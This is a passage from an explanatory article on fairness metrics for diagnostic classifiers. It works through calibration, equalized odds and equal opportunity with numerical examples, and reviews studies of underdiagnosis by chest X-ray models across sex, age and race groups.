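The score is still calibrated, and sick people now have the same average score in both groups. But two thirds of the patients in group H have lost their individual results, and nobody in group L has gained anything. The other error, the average score of healthy people, has become less equal, rising from 6.7 to 8.9 percent in group H while staying at 1.6 percent in group L.

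Pleiss and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no calibrated alternative produces fewer errors. They do not recommend the method, since most practitioners would object to withholding medical information by coin toss. In some cases the method cannot work. For example, if sick people in group L had an average score of 8 percent, even giving everyone in group H a score of 10 percent would leave the sick people there with a higher average.

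The loss is small if the groups are nearly equal to begin with. Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on data from 906 adults, using models that predicted heart disease in middle-aged and older people. They counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive and required the weighted total of errors to be equal in the two age groups. The original models almost met this requirement, so the method changed little. Even with equal totals, one age group could have more false negatives and the other more false positives.

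Both theorems about calibration concern average scores, so they do not rule out using a calibrated score to produce flags that satisfy equalized odds. But the clinic would have to flag people in the two groups at different levels of risk, as the next example shows.

### One test, two ways to choose who gets a flag

Suppose a blood test gives scores that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people. These distributions are the same in group H and group L, so the test has the same ROC curve in both. A clinic that flags everyone with a score above 1 satisfies equalized odds, because it finds 84 percent of sick people and flags 16 percent of healthy people in each group.

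If the clinic wants to flag everyone whose risk of disease is above 10 percent, it has to convert each score into a risk. It multiplies the odds of disease before the test, which are 1 to 9 in group H and 1 to 49 in group L, by the score's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the score is among sick people than among healthy people. For a score s on this test, it is e^(2s − 2).

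A score of 1 is halfway between the two averages, so it is equally common among the sick and the healthy. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the risk stays at 10 percent in group H and 2 percent in group L. A person in group L reaches a risk of 10 percent only if the likelihood ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4, which requires a score of 1.85.

| Who gets a flag | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Sensitivity | FPR | PPV |
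|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group H, score above 1 (risk above 10 percent) | 841 | 1,428 | 84 percent | 16 percent | 37 percent |
| Group L, score above 1 (risk above 2 percent) | 168 | 1,555 | 84 percent | 16 percent | 10 percent |
| Group L, score above 1.85 (risk above 10 percent) | 112 | 317 | 56 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |

If the clinic applies the same risk threshold to everyone, sensitivity is 84 percent in group H and 56 percent in group L. The gap arises because sick people in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, but those in group L need a higher score to reach the same risk. The test does not work badly in group L, and the developers had enough data from it, though a researcher who saw only these two figures might suspect otherwise.

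With this test, equal error rates require the same score cut-off in both groups, and therefore different risk thresholds. Lowering the cut-off in group L from 1.85 to 1 would find 56 more sick people and give false alarms to 1,238 more healthy people, about 22 for each additional case found. Whether that would be worthwhile, and whether the gap in sensitivity is unfair at all, depends on how much missed cases and false alarms harm patients.

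The common risk threshold does not produce predictive parity either. Even though the risks are calibrated and the threshold is 10 percent for everyone, PPV is 37 percent in group H and 26 percent in group L. This is because the threshold sets only the minimum risk for being flagged, and more of the flagged people in group H have risks well above it. Chouldechova noted this difference between calibration and predictive parity, and Garg and colleagues complain that other papers often blur it. In their example, 60 people in each of two groups have scores above the threshold. In the first group, 20 of them have a risk of 50 percent and 40 have a risk of 75 percent, so PPV is 67 percent. In the second, 40 have a risk of 50 percent and 20 have a risk of 75 percent, so PPV is 58 percent.

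### When would even the best model have unequal error rates?

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond single cases like the blood test and analyzes when error rates should differ between groups. It considers the best possible model, which gives the true probability of disease for patients with the same data. More training or a larger dataset could not improve this model, so any remaining gap in error rates must come from differences between the groups themselves.

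Pfohl and colleagues call such differences "shifts". Three simple types are particularly relevant to diagnosis.

| Type | What differs between groups | What is the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common the risk factors are | The risk for people with the same risk factors | One group smokes more |
| Label shift | Prevalence | How the disease looks in the data | One group has more exposure to an infection |
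| Presentation shift | How the disease looks in the data | Prevalence | Doctors diagnose one group later |

Covariate shift applies when the data describe causes of the disease. Suppose 20 percent of heavy smokers and 2 percent of other people develop lung cancer, whatever their group. Half of the first group smokes heavily, compared with a tenth of the second. A program flags all the heavy smokers. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 110 develop cancer and the program flags 100 of them, a sensitivity of 91 percent. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, 38 develop cancer and the program flags 20 of them, a sensitivity of 53 percent. The false positive rate is 45 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second. Risk estimates of 20 and 2 percent are calibrated in both groups, and telling the program a person's group would not improve them. The error rates differ only because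 fewer people in the second group smoke heavily, so a larger share of its cancers occur in people who do not.

Label shift applies when the disease produces the data. For example, an infection may leave marks on an X-ray that look the same in both groups, even though the infection is more common in one. The blood test is another example. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a very similar case, with average scores two standard deviations apart and prevalences of 50 and 10 percent.

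In presentation shift, the disease is equally common in each group but looks different. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose members are diagnosed later, so the same condition looks more severe on their chest X-rays. Suppose a classifier gives sick people an average score of 2 in a group with good access to doctors and 3 in a group with poor access. With a cut-off of 1, sensitivity is 84 percent in the first group and 98 percent in the second. The classifier finds disease more easily in the second group only because those patients have been ill for longer, so the group with the higher sensitivity is not always better off.

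Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. They can also differ in causes of disease that the data do not record, such as exposure to asbestos at work, so people with the same smoking history can have different risks depending on their group. Pfohl and colleagues call this difference in risk "outcome shift".

### Why does label shift preserve equalized odds?

Label shift, with a model that does not use the patient's group, is the only case Pfohl and colleagues examined that guarantees equalized odds. Under label shift, sick people in the two groups have the same distribution of X-ray findings or test results. A model that uses only these data therefore gives sick people the same distribution of scores in both groups. The same is true of healthy people, so any common threshold produces equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. This holds for a poor model as well as a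 good one, so meeting equalized odds is not evidence of a model's quality.

If the model also uses the patient's group, it can account for prevalence. For the same test result, it then estimates a lower risk in group L than in group H. A common risk threshold therefore corresponds to a higher score cut-off in group L, and equalized odds fails, as it did with the blood test.

If a model leaves out the group, its risk estimates are no longer calibrated within each group. Groups H and L together have a prevalence of 6 percent, so a model that uses only the blood test would estimate a risk of 10 percent for anyone with a score of 1.28. Flagging people above that score gives a sensitivity of 77 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups. But the actual risk at that score is 16 percent in group H and 3 percent in group L, so a doctor who relied on the estimate would underestimate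 the risk for a patient in group H and greatly overestimate it for one in group L.

Pure label shift is also a strong assumption for medical images. Among healthy people, and among sick people, images from the two groups must look the same to the model. But a chest X-ray of a healthy woman usually looks different from one of a healthy man, so a model may be able to infer the group from the image even without a group label. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the data, a model without the label behaves much like one that has it.

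### Can researchers tell which shift they have?

Pfohl and colleagues propose a check that compares groups after adjusting for a suspected cause of the gap. In the smoking example, a researcher could give heavy smokers less weight in the group that has more of them, so that they count for a tenth of each group. Sensitivity would then be 53 percent in both groups, which would suggest that smoking explains the difference. If a gap remained, the researcher would have to look for another cause.

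In simulations, the check worked as the theory predicted. Adjusting for the recorded risk factors removed the gap under covariate shift, and adjusting for the true outcome removed it under label shift if the model did not use group membership. However, the check has a serious weakness, because a badly trained model can also pass it. If a model without access to group membership misjudges the risk of heavy smokers, it makes the same mistake in both groups. Adjusting for smoking then removes the gap, even though the mistake still does more harm to the group with more smokers.

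Statistics also cannot show what caused a difference in prevalence. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a case in which a disease is more common among patients of one race because they have less access to health care. Treating the higher prevalence as a plain medical fact could hide the injustice behind it. The primer, like Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, shows that opposing causal explanations can fit the same data. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) concludes that, under presentation shift, performance gaps alone are weak evidence of a biased algorithm, because a disease need not be equally predictable in every group.

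Pfohl and colleagues assume that the data represent the patients accurately and that fairness requires better prediction for each group. The first assumption fails if doctors miss more disease in one group.

### What if prevalence changes after the model is in use?

Prevalence can also change over time. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) consider a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds in 2019 data, but where the disease had become much more common in one group by 2023. They proved that the model still satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, if the disease looks the same in each group as it did before and the hospital keeps the same cut-offs. Sensitivity is measured only among sick people and the false positive rate only among healthy people, so neither depends on how common the disease is.

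A change in one group's prevalence can break demographic parity and predictive parity even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a PPV of 50 percent in both groups. If prevalence in group L rises from 2 to 5 percent, sensitivity there stays at 90 percent, but PPV rises to 72 percent. The classifier still satisfies equal opportunity but now violates predictive parity.

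Asiaee and Aryan confirmed the pattern on artificial data. As they changed prevalence, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points, while the gap in the share of people flagged grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. They also used real datasets, but resampled them so that only prevalence changed. These experiments therefore check the mathematics, but do not show how often a disease in a real hospital becomes more common without also changing in appearance.

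*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) extends the result to the internal representations that a model computes from patient data. If these representations look the same across groups among sick people, and also among healthy people, they still do when prevalence changes. If they match only when sick and healthy people are pooled, a change in prevalence can break the match. The paper gives a new contraceptive pill that affects women but not men, and new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, as examples of what could change prevalence in one group. The second example is doubtful because new criteria may add milder or less typical cases to the sick group, and then the disease no longer looks the same in the data.

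The guarantee also depends on keeping the same score cut-offs, which a hospital may not want to do. Suppose prevalence in group L rises to 5 percent, and the clinic with the blood test updates its risk estimates to keep them calibrated but still flags everyone with a risk above 10 percent. This lowers the score cut-off in group L from 1.85 to 1.37, which raises sensitivity in that group from 56 to 73 percent and the false positive rate from 3 to 8 percent.

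## Do chest X-ray classifiers miss more disease in some groups?

Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays, with disease labels, the patient's age and sex, and sometimes race. Researchers who train classifiers on these images regularly find that the share of sick patients whom the classifier labels healthy differs between groups. They disagree about the cause. A classifier may be worse at finding disease in some groups, but the groups also differ in age and illness, and the disease labels may be wrong more often in some groups.

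### The study that started the debate

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured underdiagnosis rates in three public datasets and in all three combined.

| Dataset | Source | Images | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,858 | Sex, age, race, insurance |
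| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | Sex, age |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | Sex, age |
| Combination | All three | 707,626 | Sex, age |

The team trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on each dataset and on the datasets combined. The network received only the image, with no information about the patient. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' written reports, and an image counted as "no finding" if none of its disease labels was positive. For each dataset, the team used one threshold for all patients, choosing the one that gave the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

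In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured through Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined dataset. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, looked at individual diseases and also found less favorable results for women and patients under 20.

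ChestX-ray14 was the exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The researchers had only 37 images for estimating the over-80s' rate. The dataset's images also come from the NIH Clinical Center, an unusual hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying. *Apples-to-Apples*, a 2025 comparison of the datasets, reports fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) in 12 percent of ChestX-ray14 images and 40 percent of CheXpert images.

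Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured overdiagnosis, the share of healthy patients whom the classifier labels sick. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. The team reasoned that a classifier that was only less reliable for a group would make more errors of both kinds, so this pattern pointed to a tendency to label patients in the underdiagnosed groups healthy. The classifiers therefore violated equal opportunity, and they violated equalized odds in both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

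A third measure, the false discovery rate for "no finding", gave a different ranking. This is the share of patients declared healthy who are sick, and it tended to be lower for women and younger patients. The researchers attribute this to differences in disease prevalence. As a hypothetical example, suppose 400 of 1,000 younger patients are sick, and a classifier misses 80 of them (20 percent) and correctly clears 480 healthy ones. Of the 560 patients it clears, 14 percent are sick. Among 1,000 older patients, 800 are sick, and the classifier also misses 80 (10 percent) but correctly clears only 140 healthy ones. Of these 220 cleared patients, 36 percent are sick. The classifier is therefore twice as likely to miss disease in a sick younger patient as in a sick older one, even though its all-clears are more reliable for younger patients.

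### Why can one threshold give unequal rates?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that these results could not show whether the classifiers were biased. The groups differ in age, mix of diseases and the share of patients with no disease. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7 to 9 percent of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14 to 21 percent of younger women. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates under these conditions.

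A difference in prevalence alone has this effect only if the classifier can tell the groups apart, but a network can often recognize a patient's age from an X-ray.

Suppose a network measures how clear an image looks. Its measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for sick patients and 2 for healthy ones, and this is true of both older and younger women. The network also recognizes age and correctly adjusts the probability of "no finding". If it declares everyone with a probability above about 13 percent healthy, the results are:

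| | Women over 40 | Younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no finding | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 24 percent | 13 percent |

The network underdiagnoses younger women more often and overdiagnoses them less often, the same inverse pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Yet it separates sick from healthy patients equally well at both ages, and its probabilities are correct. The inverse pattern is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned something false about a group. The network still misses sick younger women nearly twice as often as sick older women.

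Differences in patient mix can also change the ROC curve itself. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) sorted patients by how likely a disease seemed from clinical notes written before the X-ray. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the AUC was 0.831 in the quarter of patients who seemed least likely to have it and 0.738 in the quarter who seemed most likely. A racial group with a larger share of its patients in the most likely quarter could have a lower AUC even if race did not affect how the network read an image.

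In a second comment, Mukherjee and colleagues argued that such studies have to account for confounding factors, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that they accepted several of the points about prevalence, biased training data and software-generated labels, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such classifiers in clinics.

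Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already written in their original paper that if a classifier misses more sick Black patients because the disease is less common among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage. They were asking whether sick patients in different groups had an equal chance of detection, which equal opportunity requires whatever the cause of the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues were partly answering a different question, which was what caused the gap, and they said explicitly that they did not consider the classifiers fair.

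### How much of the gap remains when the groups are matched?

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, measured how much of the racial gap came from differences in age and disease prevalence. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set the threshold for each label to give an overall false positive rate of 20 percent. They then tested the networks on the original test images and on a set resampled from them so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

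Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients in CheXpert, and two to five years younger in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, 38 percent of images from Black patients had no finding, compared with 29 percent of those from white patients.

The table shows the share of sick patients the networks missed, measured as the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" and the false negative rate for pleural effusion.

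| Label and dataset | Original test set (Black, white) | Resampled test set (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 23, 20 percent | 20, 20 percent |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 25, 19 percent | 21, 20 percent |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 29, 23 percent | 28, 22 percent |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 21, 16 percent | 20, 15 percent |

Resampling removed the gap for "no finding" in CheXpert and reduced it from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. The gaps for pleural effusion did not change. So differences in age and prevalence explain most of the racial gap for "no finding", the label that started the debate, but they don't explain why the networks missed more pleural effusion in Black patients.

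Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks really are worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. Their figures support this for CheXpert, where the AUC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. In MIMIC-CXR, however, the AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 compared with 0.89), and they had fewer false alarms (16 percent compared with 22 percent). In that dataset, the network distinguishes sick from healthy patients at least as well among Black patients as among white patients, but at the common threshold it flags a smaller share of Black patients, both sick and healthy.

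The team also tested each network on the other hospital's images. The gaps stayed much the same, which suggests that they depend more on the patients in the test set than on what the network learned from a particular training set. The two datasets could still share a bias, since both come from American hospitals and software extracted their labels from reports.

Resampling helps explain a gap but does not change what happens to patients. At the Boston hospital, the network would declare 25 percent of sick Black patients and 19 percent of sick white patients healthy. The resampled figures describe a hypothetical hospital where Black and white patients have the same ages and the same amount of disease. A check of equal opportunity for a hospital should therefore use its actual patients. A developer who finds a gap can then use resampling to look for the cause.

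Matching for age and prevalence also doesn't account for physical differences. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) examines one possible cause, breast tissue, which can leave the lung tissue behind it underexposed on an X-ray. The sex gaps Glocker and colleagues measured for "no finding" were small even before resampling, at zero in CheXpert and 2 points in MIMIC-CXR.

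### What if the records are wrong?

Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the records list some of its sick patients as healthy. A classifier trained on those records may learn to overlook the same patients, and a test that uses the same records will count those mistakes as correct.

Suppose the doctors treating group H missed 200 of its 1,000 sick people. The records then list 800 people as sick and 9,200 as healthy. The table compares three classifiers, none of which flags anyone who is really healthy.

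| Classifier | True sensitivity | Sensitivity on the records | FPR on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 1,000 sick people | 100 percent | 100 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Finds the recorded 800 and 100 of the others | 90 percent | 100 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Copies the doctors | 80 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |

The perfect classifier appears to make 200 false alarms, and the one that copies the doctors appears to make no mistakes. If there is a second group in which the doctors missed nobody, all three classifiers have a sensitivity of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 0 there. The perfect classifier then violates equalized odds on the records, while the copy satisfies it despite missing a fifth of the sick people in group H. All three satisfy equal opportunity on the records, so equal opportunity cannot distinguish the best classifier from the worst.

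Bernhardt and colleagues made this argument without numbers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the labels affected both. Such bias might hide the gap in an unfair classifier or produce a large gap in a fair one.

The example also shows that if faulty records were the only problem, a fair classifier would seem to overdiagnose the neglected group, because it would find disease that the doctors had missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the groups they considered underserved, so their results do not fit the idea that the classifiers were accurate and only the records were faulty. The true gap could be larger than the one they measured, because if a doctor and a classifier both miss a patient's disease, the patient counts as healthy and does not enter the underdiagnosis rate.

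Researchers only partly know how often the labels are wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison in which the software's "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 score of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement) against radiologists' labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether the labeling software worked equally well for different groups. Zhang and colleagues, who tested ways of making chest X-ray classifiers fairer, found significant label bias in MIMIC-CXR and think it may explain some of the gap between age groups.

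Better software would correct only some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that radiologists may read or describe images differently for different patients. They also cite evidence that emergency departments are less likely to order imaging for Black patients than for comparable white patients, and a disease that nobody looked for cannot appear in a report. Bernhardt and colleagues think having experts relabel the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. But a radiologist who rereads an X-ray can identify only disease that is visible on it, so some diseases would need confirmation from another test or from the patient's later outcome.

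Label errors are a concern in other areas of diagnostic AI too. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, classified 19 percent of the instances of bias in the studies it covered as label problems. This figure measures how often researchers reported such problems, and the review cautions against reading it as a share of the harm.

### How many sick patients does an audit need?

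Even with perfect labels, a small group may have too few sick patients to reveal a gap in sensitivity. Sensitivity is the percentage of sick patients the classifier catches, so adding healthy people to a study does not make the estimate more precise. If a classifier finds 16 of the 20 cases in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 17.5 percentage points.

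| Sick people in the group | Margin of error at 80 percent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points |

Comparing two groups is even less precise, because both estimates are uncertain. A study needs about 900 sick people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80 and 85 percent. At the prevalence in group L, finding that many sick people would mean examining 45,000 people.

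False positive rates are much easier to measure in screening than false negative rates because most people are healthy. In group L, which has 9,800 healthy people, a false positive rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of only 0.6 points. An audit of a rare disease may therefore detect small differences in false positive rates but overlook large differences in false negative rates, which are the only error rates that equal opportunity compares.

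Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used artificial data on 16 diseases and grouped the patients in 15 ways, such as by race, income or housing. They ranked these groupings by the size of the equalized odds difference and by how often it was statistically significant. The two rankings matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56. When the researchers divided each difference by the smallest difference the data could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78. They warn that an audit may find no disparity only because a group was too small.

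Chance can also create a gap. Researchers often report the difference between the highest and lowest rates among several groups. This difference is almost never zero in a sample, even if the true rates are equal, and it tends to grow with the number of groups. Counting images instead of patients can make a study look more precise than it is. The MIMIC-CXR sample that Glocker and colleagues used has 183,207 images but only 43,209 patients, and repeat X-rays of the same patient add less information than X-rays of new patients.

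### Do newer models have the same gaps?

Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, such a model compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

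One study compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert, using labels that came from radiologists rather than software. For pleural effusion and two other findings, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But the gaps in missed cases by sex, age and race were larger for the model than for the radiologists reading the same images. This shows that such gaps can appear even when radiologists supply the labels.

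The comparison is less conclusive than its P values make it seem. Yang and colleagues report P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which would be extraordinary for 666 images. They probably ran the test on the 1,000 resampled versions of the data that they used for their error bars. If so, drawing more versions would make the P values smaller without adding any patients. About 5 percent of the images in all of CheXpert come from Black patients. If the 666 images are similar, only about 36 of them do, and even fewer of those show any given disease.

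The larger datasets also had wide gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that physicians had labeled by hand. The rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45. Some of the largest gaps are based on few images. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points for multiple nodules, came from 102 images. The largest gap by age, 100 points, was for breathing tubes in the neck, which are not a disease.

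Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's gaps may arise because it encodes demographic information. From the model's internal representation of an image, they could predict whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists did little better than chance. But Glocker and colleagues had already shown why this is weak evidence. The same kind of test also gave an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients on a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which had never learned anything about race and disease. The image itself contains information about race, so finding that information inside a network does not show that the network uses it to detect disease.

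Another possible cause is a shortage of images from some groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a network performed best on men and on patients aged 40 to 64 in three datasets, and that performance was generally worse in groups with fewer training images. To address this shortage, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 artificial X-rays, with far more images of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than the real data contained. They trained a classifier on these first and then on real images.

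On average, this reduced the difference between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates by 19.3 percent, compared with training on real images alone. Most of the gap remained, as these results show:

| Dataset | Groups defined by | Real images only | Artificial images first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and race | 26 points | 21 points |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 12 points | 10 points |
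| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 61 points | 52 points |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 43 points | 35 points |

The improvements for sex and race are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The age gaps are much larger, and a lack of images is unlikely to be their main cause. Younger patients are more often healthy. The artificial images preserved this relationship because Moroianu and colleagues varied race and sex freely but kept each patient's age within five years of the original.

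The broadest recent audit is *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which tested 117 chest X-ray models. This table shows how many had a statistically significant difference between groups. The false positive rate here is the rate of false alarms, not missed disease.

| Groups defined by | FPR | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 117 | 70 | 40 |
| Sex | 106 | 54 | 28 |
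| Age | 117 | 69 | 101 |
| Insurance | 117 | 27 | 65 |

Every model violated equalized odds by race, but only 70 had a significant violation of equal opportunity. Some of that difference may be due to sample size, since false positive rates are easier to estimate. But the gaps in false positive rates were also large. In the median model, the racial group with the highest rate had 21 more false positives per 100 healthy images than the group with the lowest.

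The AUC results support part of the objection by Bernhardt and colleagues. Only 40 models differed significantly by race in how well they separated sick from healthy patients. The median AUC gap was 0.059, of which 0.035 would be expected by chance. The differences by race and sex arise largely "at the shared decision threshold", in the words of the audit's full title. But 101 models had a significant AUC gap by age, which moving a threshold cannot change.

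Other recent audits try to remove the effect of prevalence before they compare groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its test images so that differences in AUC will reflect the model. Balancing prevalence alone cannot guarantee this, because AUC depends on how severe patients' disease is and whether their labels are correct, not on how many patients are sick. The audit of 117 models has a related weakness because it pooled patients from all its hospitals. If one hospital had more Black patients and more very ill patients, a difference between hospitals would appear as a difference between races.

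## How can a classifier be made to satisfy each definition?

Developers can try to equalize a classifier's error rates by changing the data before training, penalizing unequal errors during training, or changing how scores are turned into flags after training. Hardt and colleagues proposed the last method along with their definitions. It doesn't require retraining the classifier, so a hospital could use it on software bought from someone else.

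### Equal opportunity: one threshold per group

The developer first collects scores from patients whose group and true diagnosis are on record, and draws an ROC curve for each group. For equal opportunity, the developer then picks a target sensitivity and finds each group's threshold for reaching it, which is where a horizontal line at that sensitivity crosses the group's curve. To classify a new patient, the clinic needs only the patient's score and group.

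Suppose the blood test from the earlier example works less well in group L. Healthy people in both groups still have an average score of 0, and sick people in group H still average 2, but sick people in group L average only 1.5. With a cut-off of 1 for everyone, the test detects 84 percent of sick people in group H and 69 percent in group L. To detect 84 percent in group L too, the clinic has to lower the cut-off there to 0.5, which raises that group's false positive rate from 16 to 31 percent. The lower cut-off detects 30 more of the group's 200 sick people and gives about 1,470 more healthy people a false alarm.

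The clinic could also satisfy equal opportunity by raising the cut-off in group H to 1.5. Sensitivity would then be 69 percent in both groups, and the test would miss 150 more of the 1,000 sick people in group H. The definition gives no basis for choosing between the two solutions. Hardt and colleagues choose the sensitivity that minimizes a weighted total of missed cases and false alarms, so the result depends on the weight the developer gives to each.

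This method needs no randomness as long as the score is fine-grained. If a program gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same sensitivity. Wang and colleagues used software that solves this by switching at random between two thresholds within the same group.

### Why can equalized odds require a lottery?

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the ROC plot. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the groups' curves meet. For the blood test, the curves meet only in the corners, where the clinic flags nobody or everybody. Everywhere else, the curve for group H is higher.

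A clinic cannot move group L above its own curve, but it can move group H below its curve by deciding some results at random. Any point under both curves is then available to both groups. The best of these points form the lower curve, which here is group L's. With more than two groups, the group with the lowest curve at each false positive rate sets the limit there.

If the clinic wants a false positive rate of 16 percent, it has to accept a sensitivity of 69 percent in both groups. It keeps the cut-off of 1 in group L. In group H, it could flag everyone who scores above 3 and nobody who scores below 0.78, and give each person in between a 73 percent chance of being flagged. Chance would decide whether about 2,670 people were flagged, and 197 of them would be sick but not flagged.

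The table compares the options.

| Rule | Sensitivity (H, L) | FPR (H, L) | Missed cases (H, L) | False alarms (H, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1 for everyone | 84, 69 percent | 16, 16 percent | 159, 62 | 1,428, 1,555 |
| Equal opportunity | 84, 84 percent | 16, 31 percent | 159, 32 | 1,428, 3,024 |
| Equalized odds at 16 percent FPR | 69, 69 percent | 16, 16 percent | 309, 62 | 1,428, 1,555 |
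| Equalized odds at 84 percent sensitivity | 84, 84 percent | 31, 31 percent | 159, 32 | 2,777, 3,024 |

Compared with a single cut-off, equalized odds at a 16 percent false positive rate results in 150 more missed cases in group H and changes nothing in group L. Critics call this leveling down. Equalized odds with sensitivity kept at 84 percent avoids the extra missed cases, but it produces 1,349 more false alarms in group H than equal opportunity does, again with no benefit to group L.

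Such a lottery has the same drawbacks as the coin toss that Pleiss and colleagues described. It discards information that the clinic already has, and neither group benefits. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) points out that it is also unfair within group H, because people lose their flags by chance rather than because they are harder to diagnose. A developer can limit the randomness with the method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025), which picks the lottery expected to change the fewest of the original decisions.

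The AIF360 software library includes a tool called "calibrated equalized odds postprocessing" that, despite its name, does not produce equalized odds. It uses the coin-toss method from Pleiss and colleagues. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, lists the tool's possible targets as equal opportunity or predictive equality, together with calibration, and notes that the tool guarantees neither.

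### The cost in the original credit example

Hardt and colleagues compared the two definitions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers at a given score do not default, and calculated the lender's profit under several rules for four racial groups.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3 percent |
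| Equal opportunity | 92.8 percent |
| Equalized odds | 80.2 percent |
| Demographic parity | 69.8 percent |

Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much profit as equal opportunity did. The scores predicted default best among white people, and under equalized odds the lender could not use that extra accuracy. The lender also had to choose at random between two thresholds in each group.

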